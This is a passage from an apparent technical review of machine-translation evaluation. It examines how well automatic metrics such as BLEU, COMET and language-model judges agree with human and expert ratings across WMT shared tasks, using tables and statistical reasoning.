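For most reference-based metrics, though, the outliers had inflated correlations only modestly. Removing them lowered BLEU's correlation in ten of the 12 language pairs, but the median change was a drop of less than 0.04, and the correlation stayed at 0.79 or higher in ten of the 12. YiSi-1's correlation never fell below 0.85. Correlations fell to near or below zero only when Ma and colleagues went on to discard most of the remaining systems.

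In Gujarati to English, removing the worst system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97, because most metrics had overrated that system. Reporting only the correlation without outliers would hide this error, so Mathur and colleagues advised against it. The results also depend on the cutoff, since a cutoff of 3, another common choice, would have kept both the Gujarati system ($z$ = −2.6) and online-X ($z$ = −2.7).

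*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) explains that outliers have limited influence on soft pairwise accuracy, a later measure of agreement between metrics and human judges. Once the judges and the metric both separate two systems with certainty, a wider gap between the systems does not change the score.

Differences between systems can still inflate a correlation when researchers pool individual outputs. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) pooled about 56,000 outputs from ten systems and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.53 between four metrics and a score for how well the conversation succeeded. Within each of the two strongest systems, the correlations were close to zero. A narrower range of quality could explain the drop, but small samples can't, because each system had about 5,600 outputs.

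### What a difference in BLEU meant to people

Developers choosing between two systems usually pick the one with the higher score and rarely calculate a correlation. Mathur and colleagues therefore tested whether metrics led to the same decisions as human ratings, using all 1,362 pairs of systems that shared a language pair. For each pair of systems, they tested whether the human scores differed by more than chance would explain, then did the same for the metric scores.

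People rated one system significantly better than the other in half the pairs where the difference in BLEU was not statistically significant. They saw no significant difference in more than half the pairs where the BLEU difference was significant but less than 3 points, and in about a quarter of the pairs where it was between 3 and 5 points. Many papers of the time claimed progress based on 1 or 2 BLEU points.

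This makes it hard to set a threshold for which improvements deserve publication. A threshold high enough to exclude empty improvements would also exclude many real ones, and keeping every good idea would require a threshold below the level at which a difference in BLEU is significant. The pattern was the same among only the neural systems submitted by research teams, so it didn't depend on including the online services.

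Reiter (2020), in *Small differences in BLEU are meaningless*, summarised the result as a 50% chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring system when it leads by 1 or 2 points. He estimated from the graphs that 95% confidence would require a lead of about 10 points. In most of the other cases behind the 50% figure, people had no significant preference, rather than preferring the system with the lower BLEU score. If they had to choose one system from every pair, they would probably agree with BLEU more than half the time.

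One reader of Reiter's article argued that BLEU could still have guided real progress from system A to a clearly better system Z, even though each step between them might be too small to confirm. Reiter replied that researchers mostly use BLEU to claim that their system slightly beats the best existing one, which requires an evaluation that can detect small differences. Both arguments can hold, since BLEU could be useful over many steps and still be poor evidence for any one of them.

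Two systems can differ in quality even when the difference between their human scores isn't significant, because the test depends on the number of ratings. English-to-German systems had about 2,150 ratings each, and French-to-German systems had 400. On the standardised scale, a gap of roughly 0.06 would be significant for English-to-German, but French-to-German would need a gap of about 0.14. Some of BLEU's apparent false alarms may therefore be real improvements that the human evaluation was too small to confirm. Larger collections of system pairs have since given more precise estimates.

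Other metrics made fewer mistakes than BLEU. When chrF, ESIM or YiSi-1 missed a difference that people saw, that difference was usually much smaller than the ones BLEU missed. Mathur and colleagues recommended these three in place of BLEU and TER, an older metric that counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. They still considered all automatic metrics inadequate for establishing a significant improvement over earlier work, and advised researchers to confirm small gains with human evaluation.

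The five metrics also made many of the same mistakes. BLEU and TER shared 80% of their errors, and more than half of each metric's errors were common to all five. The metrics may have a common weakness, such as their dependence on the same reference translation. But their designs are quite different, so their shared disagreement with the human ratings could also mean that the ratings were wrong. The following year, Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* by asking professional linguists to rate some of the disputed translations again.

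## Later shared tasks with expert raters and stronger systems

In the 2020 metrics task, every metric ranked the German-to-English system Tohoku above its rival OPPO, but the human raters preferred OPPO by 84.6 points to 81.5. Mathur and colleagues hired ten professional linguists to score both systems again, and the linguists preferred Tohoku by 81.7 to 81.0.

The linguists also scored the two best English-to-German systems and a human translation:

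| Raters | OPPO | Tohoku | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original raters | 87.4 | 88.6 | 85.1 |
| Professional linguists | 73.7 | 74.7 | 84.1 |

The original raters' standardised scores put OPPO ahead of Tohoku, but their raw scores, shown here, did not. The linguists ranked Tohoku first among the systems on both measures, as did most of the metrics. They also ranked the human translation first overall, by more than nine points, where the original raters had placed it last.

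Mathur and colleagues concluded that metrics can help find incorrect human ratings. The evidence from the two machine systems is weak. The linguists' scores differ by about a point or less, and the researchers picked these pairs because the ratings and the metrics disagreed. If chance had caused the disagreement, a second round of ratings would probably have moved toward the metrics even with equally unskilled raters. Nobody re-rated pairs on which people and metrics agreed, so we don't know how often the linguists would have overturned those rankings too. The German-to-English raters had also compared each output with a reference, while the linguists compared it with the German source. Chance is much less likely to explain the human translation's nine-point lead.

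### Professional translators rank the 2020 systems again

Freitag and colleagues ran a far larger test on the same year's data. They took the full English-to-German test set (1,418 segments) and the full Chinese-to-English test set (2,000 segments), and chose ten translations of each. Seven of the German translations and eight of the English ones came from machine systems, including all the top systems in WMT's human ranking. The others were human translations.

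Six professional translators per language pair marked errors under MQM, and three of them covered each segment. Each translator annotated all ten versions of a document, so a strict annotator penalised every system alike. This mattered because the strictest Chinese-to-English annotator gave an average penalty of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50, while the best and worst machine systems were only 0.82 points apart. Separate groups of professionals and crowd workers also rated the translations on a simpler scale from 0 to 6.

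The new ranking of the machine systems was quite different from WMT's. DiDi's Chinese-to-English system fell from second to seventh of eight. For English to German, eTranslation rose from last to third of seven, and an anonymous online service, Online-B, fell from third to sixth.

The published scores show how many pairs of machine systems each evaluation put in the same order as MQM:

| Evaluation | English to German (21 pairs) | Chinese to English (28 pairs) |
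|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters | 14 | 18 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | 19 | 16 |
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 20 | 27, plus one tie |
| Average automatic metric | about 17 | about 20 |

The average metric did better than random ordering, which would get half the pairs right, and better than WMT's raters. Freitag and colleagues reported that almost every metric correlated more closely with MQM than WMT's human scores did.

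Lack of expertise was only part of the problem with WMT's ratings. For English to German, crowd workers agreed with MQM on 19 of 21 system pairs when they rated every segment of every system once. WMT had collected fewer than half as many ratings, on different documents for different systems. Its raters for this language pair were researchers and translators, so sparse and uneven sampling may have made the ratings less reliable than inexperience did.

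For Chinese to English, crowd workers did little better than chance even with complete coverage, while professionals using the same simple scale matched MQM almost perfectly. Because these professionals were a different group from the MQM annotators and used a different method, their agreement is good evidence that the MQM ranking reflects real differences in quality.

Reliable rankings still required many expert ratings. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reaching a Kendall correlation of 0.9 with the full MQM ranking would take about 950 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

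### How much of the disagreement came from the raters

Replacing WMT's original human scores with MQM scores raised the metrics' average Pearson correlation with human judgments from 0.54 to 0.88 for English to German, and from 0.32 to 0.55 for Chinese to English. The systems and metric scores were the same in both calculations, so much of the metrics' apparent failure on these systems came from WMT's original human scores.

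A simple check shows whether rater error is a sufficient explanation. Suppose that metrics and WMT's raters agreed only because both partly tracked the quality that MQM measures. Then

$$r_{\text{metric, WMT}} = r_{\text{metric, MQM}} \times r_{\text{WMT, MQM}}$$

For English to German, WMT's scores and MQM had a correlation of 0.62 across the seven machine systems. Multiplying this by 0.88 gives 0.54, the correlation Freitag and colleagues found. Errors in WMT's ratings that were unrelated to the metrics are enough to explain the low figure.

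For Chinese to English, the correlation between WMT's scores and MQM was only 0.28, so the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.15 between metrics and WMT's raters. The actual correlation was 0.32. With eight systems the difference could be chance, but another plausible explanation is that WMT's raters judged each output against the same reference translation that most metrics used, so a good translation that differed from it could lose points with both.

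The higher correlations with MQM don't mean that the metrics ranked the best systems well. In the English-to-German set, the weakest system, Online-A, had 2.99 penalty points, while the other six had between 2.02 and 2.48. Online-A accounts for over 60% of the variance in the MQM scores. The outlier rule from the 2019 reanalysis would remove it, along with Online-B, the weakest Chinese-to-English system.

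Pair counts give a rough estimate of how well the metrics ranked the other systems. Even if the average metric ordered every pair with Online-A correctly, it must have ordered about 11 of the other 15 pairs correctly, or 75%. For Chinese to English, the same calculation gives at least 13 of 21 pairs, or 63%, among seven systems within half a penalty point of each other.

This is the closest thing in the 2020 data to a top-N analysis with expert ratings. The average metric is often wrong but still better than chance, as the restriction-of-range model predicts, and there is no sign of the negative correlations from 2019. However, the result covers only two language pairs and averages over many metrics, so individual metrics could have done much worse.

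### Learned metrics on strong machine systems

When two metrics score the same systems, the range of quality, the sample size and the errors in the human ratings are the same for both. A large difference between their correlations with those ratings is therefore better evidence of a fault in one of them than a low correlation alone.

Mathur and colleagues reported correlations with WMT's own ratings before and after removing outliers. English to Chinese had none. Like COMET, BLEURT-Extended is a metric built by training a pretrained language model on earlier human ratings.

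| Metric | English to Czech | English to German | German to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.83 → 0.39 | 0.93 → 0.83 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.93 |
| chrF | 0.83 → 0.31 | 0.96 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 0.92 |
| COMET | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.97 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.77 | 0.01 |
| BLEURT-Extended | 0.99 → 0.96 | 0.97 → 0.87 | 0.99 → 0.82 | 0.93 |

For English to Czech, removing two outliers made BLEU and chrF look far worse than the learned metrics. All the metrics that match words or characters put Online-B well ahead of every other system, but people ranked it seventh. Most of the learned metrics scored it about right. A developer relying on BLEU would have chosen the wrong system. Neither a narrow range of quality nor noisy ratings can explain that error, because COMET scored Online-B correctly from the same data.

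For English to Chinese, however, BLEU had a correlation of 0.93 with human scores, while COMET had almost none. Mathur and colleagues noted that some metrics made major errors in scoring one system, NiuTrans. Learned metrics in 2020 avoided one kind of mistake but could make others just as large.

The expert ratings also did not show a clear advantage for newer metrics. Freitag and colleagues found that metrics using more than surface wording generally agreed somewhat better with MQM, but not consistently. A group of older metrics including BLEU and chrF had an average Kendall correlation of 0.68 for English to German, compared with 0.64 for all metrics. For Chinese to English, the group averaged 0.34, compared with 0.44 for all metrics.

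### Human translations as test systems

Both papers also tested metrics on human translations by treating them as the output of another system. Under MQM, professional translators ranked every human translation above every machine system in both language pairs. The best German human translation had 0.75 penalty points per segment, compared with 2.02 for the best machine system.

Adding a translation that is clearly better than the rest widens the range of quality. In the simple statistical model, this should raise a metric's correlation with human judgments. If the correlation falls instead, restriction of range can't be the cause.

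For English to German, even WMT's raters gave one of the human translations the highest score. The table shows the results after Mathur and colleagues removed outliers and added that translation to the remaining 11 machine systems. COMET-QE is a version of COMET that doesn't use reference translations.

| Metric | Machine systems only | With the human translation | With the human translation and a paraphrased reference |
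|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| chrF | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| COMET | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| BLEURT-Extended | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| COMET-QE | 0.83 | 0.89 | Not applicable |

BLEU's correlation with the human scores fell by almost half because it gave the best translation one of the lowest scores. The metrics that compare surface wording ranked about ten machine systems above that translation. COMET's correlation barely changed, and COMET-QE's rose.

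The last column suggests that the reference is a cause. Linguists had reworded an existing reference as much as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures. With this version, nearly all reference-based metrics scored the human translations above every machine system. Ordinary references often follow the source's structure closely, as machine translations do, so a freer translation matches them less well. Adding a second ordinary reference rarely helped.

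The MQM ratings make the problem look worse. When Freitag and colleagues included human translations, the average Kendall correlation between metrics and MQM fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for English to German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese to English. These averages imply that a typical metric correctly ordered only about three of the 15 German pairs involving a human translation, and that for Chinese to English it ranked the human translation above fewer than one of the eight machine systems on average. Random scores would have done much better, so the metrics are systematically biased.

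WMT's Chinese-to-English raters had the same bias. They scored that human translation below all eight machine systems, and including it raised the metrics' average Kendall correlation with their scores from 0.31 to 0.43. Mathur and colleagues, who had only those ratings for this language pair, wrote that most metrics placed the human translation "more or less correctly". The professionals' ratings later suggested that both the metrics and the raters had ranked it too low.

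Some of the original English-to-German ratings may also have favoured literal wording. WMT's raters ranked the linguists' paraphrased translation last of the ten versions, while the MQM annotators ranked it third, ahead of every machine system. Freitag and colleagues suggested that inexperienced raters prefer literal translations because such translations are easier to check. MQM annotators can deduct points only for errors they identify.

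Human translations are an imperfect stand-in for very good machine translations. In the 2020 data, the German machine systems lost over four times as many penalty points for mistranslations as human translators did, but the humans lost more for adding material that wasn't in the source. A metric could score human translations inaccurately and still rank machine systems well. But a metric that penalises free wording would also give too low a score to machine systems that translate more freely, and these may be more common now that many translation systems are general-purpose language models.

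### Language models as translators and as metrics

In 2021 the metrics task began using its own expert ratings, starting with news and TED talks. By 2024 language models were translating many of the test texts, and it was unclear whether metrics trained on the output of older systems could judge these translations. In the 2024 task, which covered three language pairs, metrics fine-tuned on human ratings still performed well on them. But this result is for all the entries together, so it doesn't show how well the metrics ranked the best few.

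Large language models are now also used as metrics. In the 2025 task, Lavie and colleagues found that these models ranked systems well, but that older reference-based metrics were better at scoring single segments.

These results are compatible because averaging removes some errors and not others. Suppose that a metric's error on a segment has a random part with standard deviation $\nu$, and a bias toward or against each system with standard deviation $\beta$. Over a test set of $n$ segments, the variance of its system-level error is

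$$\sigma_e^2 = \beta^2 + \frac{\nu^2}{n}$$

Averaging over 1,000 segments shrinks the random error to about a thirtieth of its size on a single segment but leaves the bias unchanged. A language model could therefore score single passages erratically and still rank systems well, provided its errors don't favour particular systems. BLEU's scoring of Online-B in English to Czech is an example of bias, which more test data would not fix.

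Language models don't need to be very large to rank systems well. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues tested open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which scored a translation, listed its errors and proposed corrections in a single response. The models' system-level correlations with human judgments were higher than those of conventional neural metrics and than the agreement between human annotators.

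### Human agreement as a ceiling

A metric can agree with people more than people agree with each other, even in a sound comparison. Suppose two human evaluations have the same reliability $\rho_h$ and independent errors. Their correlation with each other is $\rho_h$, because both contain errors. By the attenuation formula, a perfect metric's correlation with either evaluation is $\sqrt{\rho_h}$, which is higher.

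If two human evaluations correlate at 0.64, for example, the ceiling for a metric's correlation with either one is 0.80. A metric that reaches 0.70 agrees with them more closely than they agree with each other. After correcting for errors in the ratings, its correlation with true quality is about 0.88, compared with 0.80 for one of the human evaluations. The metric would be the better guide, though an average of several human evaluations could still be better.

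This reasoning fails if the metric and the raters share errors, as they seem to have done for Chinese to English. A metric trained on human ratings could learn a preference for literal wording. If new raters have the same preference, the metric's correlation could rise above the ceiling without the metric judging quality any better.

Human rankings also become less consistent among the best systems. Zouhar and colleagues ran their English-to-Japanese evaluation with one, two, three and four translations on screen at a time. The four sets of average scores let us check how well human rankings agree when only the top N systems are compared.

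All four evaluations had the same five translations at the top. On average, any two evaluations agreed on the order of 98% of the pairs that included at least one of the bottom five, but only 76% of the pairs within the top five, counting ties as half. The human translation came fifth when annotators saw one version at a time, tied for fourth when they saw two, and came third when they saw three or four.

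Some of this variation may come from the different screen layouts, but chance can explain much of it. With 97 segments and two sets of annotators, a system's average could easily move by a point, and several of the top systems were less than a point apart. A metric that agreed with one of these rankings on three-quarters of the pairs of top systems would do about as well as another human evaluation.

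More ratings would reduce this noise, but they wouldn't reveal errors that most annotators miss. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's ESA annotations with those of highly skilled professional translators who used a more thorough process. The translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, while WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that the translators found.

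Two automatic error detectors, xCOMET-XXL and a GPT-4o prompt called GEMBA-MQM, covered between 33% and 44% of the errors that the skilled translators marked, more than WMT's annotators did. However, a detector can raise its coverage by marking more text, correct or not. If some of the extra marks are real errors, scoring the detector against WMT's annotations treats them as false alarms. This matters most for strong translation systems, whose remaining errors are more likely to be subtle.

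Repeated expert ratings help separate these effects. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) uses the 2023 MQM data for English to German and Chinese to English, in which every segment has three independent rounds of annotation. Researchers can therefore score one round of human annotation against another, as they would score a metric.

### The 2026 shared task

WMT's switch to contrastive ESA for 2026 should help distinguish the best systems. In the trial by Zouhar and colleagues, showing annotators three translations at once instead of one reduced their average disagreement from 20 points to 17 and the time per segment by 31%. If the disagreement is random, these gains together would halve the annotation time needed for a given precision.

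With this method, a translation gets a slightly lower score when a better one is on the same screen. Zouhar and colleagues considered this bias negligible in practice.

WMT also planned to sample weaker systems less and less as the evaluation went on, which would leave annotators more time for the systems that are hardest to separate. This may help only a little in judging metrics, because extra ratings raised the expected correlation only slightly in the earlier example of closely matched systems.

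The change to references could have the opposite effect. WMT planned to produce them by having people edit machine translations, or by generating and selecting them automatically, and to have no human reference for many language pairs. Editors usually keep whatever the machine got right, so an edited reference will tend to share wording with the system that produced the draft. Metrics that compare wording could then favour that system and others like it. The paraphrased references of 2020 helped because they moved away from typical machine wording, which edited references stay close to.

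Reference-free metrics avoid this problem. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes one that asked GPT-5.4 for a quality score without step-by-step reasoning or a list of errors. Garland and Berger developed it on ordinary ESA ratings from earlier years because there was little contrastive data, and warned that nobody could know in advance how the new human scores would differ. Other teams had the same difficulty, so a metric's results in 2026 may partly reflect how well it adapted to a new kind of rating.

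WMT held the conference in Budapest at the end of October. *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the conference's findings paper on automatic evaluation as "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", a title that states the main result. This fits what Guttmann and colleagues found with small language models.

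## How large a score gap must be before humans agree

The analysis of 1,362 system pairs from 2019 tested whether metrics and people choose the same system in each pair. Two later studies led by Microsoft researchers had enough pairs to show how agreement depends on the gap between the two systems' metric scores.

### Agreement on 3,344 pairs of systems

In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) used 2.3 million human ratings of 4,380 systems. Microsoft had collected the ratings from 2018 to early 2021 to check whether new models were improvements. For each comparison, paid bilingual speakers rated translations of about 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. They saw the source text but no reference translation, and each rater scored both systems' translations of the same sentences.

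Across all 3,344 system pairs, COMET ranked the two systems in the same order as people did in 83.4% of cases, and BLEU did so in 74.6%. We can also use the published figures to split the pairs by how clearly people separated the two systems, as measured by the p-value. This is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference in human scores at least as large as the one observed.

| Metric | No significant human difference (1,627 pairs) | p between 0.05 and 0.001 (541 pairs) | p below 0.001 (1,176 pairs) |
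|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 70% | 90.6% | 99.2% |
| COMET without a reference | 70% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| chrF | 61% | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| BLEU | 60% | 74.3% | 94.6% |

Every metric does worse on closer pairs, as the restriction-of-range model predicts. Part of the disagreement in the first column comes from errors in the human ratings. If the human gaps in that group ranged evenly from zero to the threshold for significance, even a perfect metric would match only about 80% of the human orderings, because the human ratings would put the rest in the wrong order. COMET matches 70%, which is not far below this limit.

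The middle column is stronger evidence against BLEU. People did see a difference in these pairs, and COMET agreed with their preference in about 90% of them, while BLEU agreed in about 75%. Both metrics scored the same pairs, so the difference of 16 percentage points comes from the metrics. BLEU contradicted a significant human preference in 203 pairs, where its median score gap was 1.3 BLEU points.

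These figures may overstate BLEU's accuracy, because Microsoft's developers used it to decide which new models to send for human evaluation. If a model lowered BLEU, raters never saw it, even if they would have liked it. Among 161 pairs of successive in-house models that people clearly separated, BLEU ordered 160 (99.4%) correctly and COMET 158 (98.1%). Among 246 comparisons with another company's system, where BLEU had no part in the selection, BLEU ordered 90.7% correctly and COMET 98.4%. Kocmi and colleagues suspected that relying on BLEU had led developers to reject good models, but they called the evidence indirect because nobody rated the rejected models.

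They also traced COMET's near-zero correlation for English to Chinese in 2020 to a technical fault. The submitted scores were invalid for one system's output, which was tokenized (split into separate units), and COMET gave valid scores when they reran it. The near-zero correlation is therefore poor evidence that learned metrics misjudge quality.

### From a gap to a rate of agreement

Developers don't know in advance how far apart human scores will be, so they need a rule based on the metric's own scores, such as a significance test. When Kocmi and colleagues kept only the system pairs where the metric difference was significant, COMET's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 95.1% and BLEU's from 74.6% to 83.4%. But the test also discarded real differences, since people had a significant preference in 27% of the pairs where the BLEU difference was not significant. A larger test set also makes smaller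 gaps significant, including gaps too small for people to notice.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, therefore related agreement to the size of the gap itself, which stays roughly constant as a test set grows. They extended the Microsoft collection to 6,530 pairs. For each possible gap, they took the 300 pairs with the closest gaps and calculated the share that the metric ordered as people did. They then fitted a smooth curve,

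$$f(x) = \frac{\varphi_1}{1 + e^{-\varphi_2 x}}$$

where $x$ is the gap, $\varphi_1$ is the highest agreement the metric can reach, and $\varphi_2$ sets how quickly agreement rises. The published thresholds imply a ceiling of about 89% for BLEU and 99% for CometKiwi, Unbabel's reference-free metric. The simple statistical model has no such ceiling, since a large enough gap should outweigh any error of typical size. BLEU's ceiling suggests that it sometimes makes very large errors, as it did with Online-B in English to Czech.

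The table lists the score gaps required for three levels of agreement with humans. For the learned metrics, 1 point is a hundredth of the usual range. The last two columns apply the curves to one pair of systems from WMT's 2023 task.

| Metric | Gap for 70% | Gap for 80% | Gap for 90% | Gain in the example | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.39 | 2.34 | Never | 1.0 | 64% |
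| chrF | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 | 1.2 | 74% |
| COMET (2022) | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.1 | 55% |
| CometKiwi | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 91% |
| xCOMET | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 | 2.4 | 93% |

Suppose a developer requires 80% expected agreement with human judges before replacing the old system. People preferred the new system, which gains 1.0 point on BLEU and 0.9 on CometKiwi. The BLEU gain is less than half of the gain needed for 80% agreement, while the CometKiwi gain is well above the gain needed. The two systems' scores barely differ on the 2022 version of COMET.

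The developer can't use the curves to decide what to do when the metrics disagree like this, because each percentage is an average over all pairs with that gap on one metric, whatever the other metrics show. A developer who tried five metrics and reported the one that cleared the threshold would be right less often than the percentages in the table, so the developer has to choose the metric before seeing the scores.

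The example was one of six random pairs with a BLEU gap of about 1 point. BLEU ordered three of the six correctly. In one of the other three, all ten metrics scored the same system higher but people chose the other one, so a pair can be misordered even when the metrics all agree.

### The same gap on different systems

The thresholds are averages, and some kinds of system pairs are much harder to rank than others. Humans agreed with a 2-point BLEU lead about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built them. Unrelated systems differ more in style and in the kinds of errors they make, and these differences affect BLEU scores even when they don't affect quality. Some of the contrast could also come from the earlier selection by BLEU, because the new collection includes the old one. CometKiwi was almost as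 accurate on unrelated systems as on related ones.

Agreement was also lower for newer systems. CometKiwi correctly ordered 84.3% of the pairs from 2019 to 2021 and 74.5% of those from 2022 and 2023, while BLEU fell from 73.9% to 61.3%. Kocmi and colleagues gave three possible reasons: the newer systems may be closer in quality, the test texts covered many more domains, and the rating method had changed.

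Almost none of those systems were large language models. *In the Blind* (2026) tested metrics on output from 37 systems in WMT's 2025 evaluation and found average system-level Kendall correlations of 0.29 for MetricX, 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET. If there were no ties, the metrics would have put about 65%, 59% and 56% of system pairs in the right order. A weighted combination of the three did no better than MetricX alone. The 2024 percentages are therefore probably optimistic for comparisons of recent language models.

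The curves combine pairs of poor systems with equally close pairs of excellent ones, so none of this shows that metrics are worse at judging good translations. Kocmi and colleagues lacked the data to check whether a rise from 20 to 21 BLEU is as reliable as a rise from 60 to 61. That would require the comparison described earlier, between pairs of weak systems and pairs of strong systems that are equally close in quality.

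### The same score from different systems

Even a fairly large gap can mislead if the metric favours one of the two systems. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, looked for such bias in the 2023 Chinese-to-English data, where xCOMET had a high segment-level correlation of 0.65 with MQM scores. Among segments that xCOMET scored 0.7 out of 1, those from the system people ranked best had an average MQM score of −5.2, while those from the lowest-ranked system averaged −10.2, about twice as many penalty points.

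To measure the effect, they fitted a single curve to the segments from all the systems, predicting each segment's human score from its metric score. They then subtracted each system's average human score from its average predicted score. A negative difference means the metric underrated the system.

| System | Human score | xCOMET score | Predicted human score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
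| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.10 | 0.889 | −2.92 | −0.82 |
| GPT-4 | −2.31 | 0.893 | −2.80 | −0.49 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.57 | 0.831 | −4.58 | +2.00 |

xCOMET underrated both of the top systems, but it underrated Lan-BridgeMT by 0.33 points more. People had put Lan-BridgeMT ahead by only 0.21, so xCOMET reversed the order. It overrated NLLB-Greedy enough to lift it from 15th place to 12th.

A metric can have a high segment-level correlation with human judgments and still score everything from a particular system slightly too high or too low. Most of the variation between segments comes from differences between good and bad translations within each system, which the metric can detect despite this bias.

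Von Däniken and colleagues defined a metric's system dependence as the distance between the most overrated and the most underrated system, which is 2.82 points for xCOMET here. This number reflects both bias towards particular systems and random error. Even if a metric made the same random errors on every system, a score of 0.7 from an excellent system would more often be a good translation scored too low, and the same score from a poor system would more often be a bad translation scored too high. The excellent system would therefore look underrated and the poor one overrated.

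The systems' average human scores span 4.47 points. A metric that carried no information would predict the overall average for every system, so its system dependence would also be 4.47. BLEU's is 4.23, nearly as high, mostly because BLEU carries little information about single segments. This noise pulls the predictions toward the average but doesn't change the expected order of the systems, so the reversal at the top must come from either a real bias between those two systems or chance.

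The researchers tested whether chance could explain the system dependence by repeatedly splitting one system's ratings in half and treating the halves as separate systems. For Chinese to English, the largest differences between halves were 0.63 to 1.14 points, depending on the metric, and every metric's actual system dependence was higher. For English to German, which had fewer ratings, the chance differences sometimes overlapped with the actual system dependence. The test rules out small samples as the main cause for Chinese to English, but it can't separate favouritism from the noise effect, because both halves come from the same system and so don't differ in quality.

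### Credit for being uncertain

Soft pairwise accuracy, WMT's replacement for pairwise accuracy, compares how certain the human and metric orderings are. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* defines it as

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \left|p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

for $N$ systems, where $p^h_{ij}$ comes from the human scores and $p^m_{ij}$ from the metric. To get each $p$, a program randomly swaps the two systems' scores on individual segments, recalculates the gap, and repeats this 1,000 times. The share of repetitions with a gap at least as large as the real one is $p$. A value near 0 means that system $i$ is clearly ahead, a value near 1 that $j$ is, and 0.5 that they are level.

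In this example, people very slightly prefer system A to the other system, with a $p$ of 0.45. The metrics are invented, and the last column shows the scores they would get if people had clearly preferred A.

| Metric's result | Pairwise accuracy, close pair | Soft credit, close pair | Soft credit if people clearly preferred A ($p$ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B very slightly ahead ($p$ = 0.55) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
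| A clearly ahead ($p$ = 0.02) | 1 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| B clearly ahead ($p$ = 0.98) | 0 | 0.47 | 0.04 |

On the close pair, the metric that ranks the two systems in the wrong order scores higher than the one that confidently ranks them in the right order, because the first metric's uncertainty matches that of the human scores.

Soft pairwise accuracy compares metrics more precisely than pairwise accuracy does. For English to German in 2022, pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different values, while soft pairwise accuracy gave each one a different value and raised the number of significant differences between metrics from 108 to 163.

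For the best systems, though, a high value can be misleading. A metric that gave every system the same score would always have a $p$ of 0.5 and would get 0.95 on the close pair above, even though it could not rank anything. The measure also penalises a metric that correctly detects a difference too small for the human evaluation to confirm. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, add that p-values do not measure the size of a difference or the probability that one system is better, and they regard the result as a rough indicator of agreement.

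### How many human ratings a small gap needs

Metrics may well detect differences that a human evaluation misses, because metric averages vary little from sample to sample, while human averages vary a lot. But human averages are right in the long run, and metric averages may be wrong however large the sample. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, separated these errors by simulating repeated evaluations with WMT's into-English data from 2016 to 2019. BLEU ordered 14.1% of system pairs differently from people. It would still have been wrong on 12.7% with an unlimited test set and noise-free human scores, so noise explains little of the disagreement across all these pairs. The analysis assumes that the raters were unbiased, which the later expert ratings call into question.

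A metric can still be more accurate than a small human evaluation. BERTScore, which compares word vectors much as BERTr does, was as accurate as about 600 human ratings per system. It also showed a significant difference for over half the pairs of systems where the human ratings didn't.

Close pairs need far more ratings than that. Wei and Jia imagined a perfect annotator who gives every sentence its true score. Sentences still differ in quality, with a standard deviation of about 19 points on the 100-point scale, so an average depends on which sentences are in the sample. Detecting a difference of $d$ points between two independent samples, with 95% power at the 5% level, takes about

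$$n = \frac{2 \times 19.3^2 \times (1.96 + 1.64)^2}{d^2}$$

sentences per system, or nearly 10,000 for a difference of one point. The five best Chinese-to-English systems in 2019 were within three points of each other.

Gao and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence in a method called prediction-powered evaluation. People rate a small sample of passages, and the metric scores those passages and many others. The estimated difference between two systems is

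$$\hat\delta = \bar d_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{unrated}} - \bar f_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

where $\bar d$ is the average human difference, $\bar f$ the average metric difference, and $\lambda$ a weight estimated from the data.

Suppose a new system leads by 1.5 points in human ratings of 100 passages. The metric puts it ahead by 2.5 points on those passages but by 2.0 on 800 others, so the rated passages probably happened to suit it. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, we subtract half of that 0.5-point difference from the human lead, which lowers the estimate to 1.25. If the metric overrated the new system by the same amount on every passage, both metric leads would rise equally and the bias would cancel out. For a fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is therefore right on average even when the metric is biased.

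In tests on six WMT datasets, intervals based only on GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model, could be far too narrow, containing the true difference in human ratings about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Intervals that combined the metric with human ratings came close to 95% and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. With only 20 rated passages, however, the standard version of the test could find a difference between equal systems in more than 10% of simulations, over twice the intended 5%. A version based on random swaps stayed near 5%.

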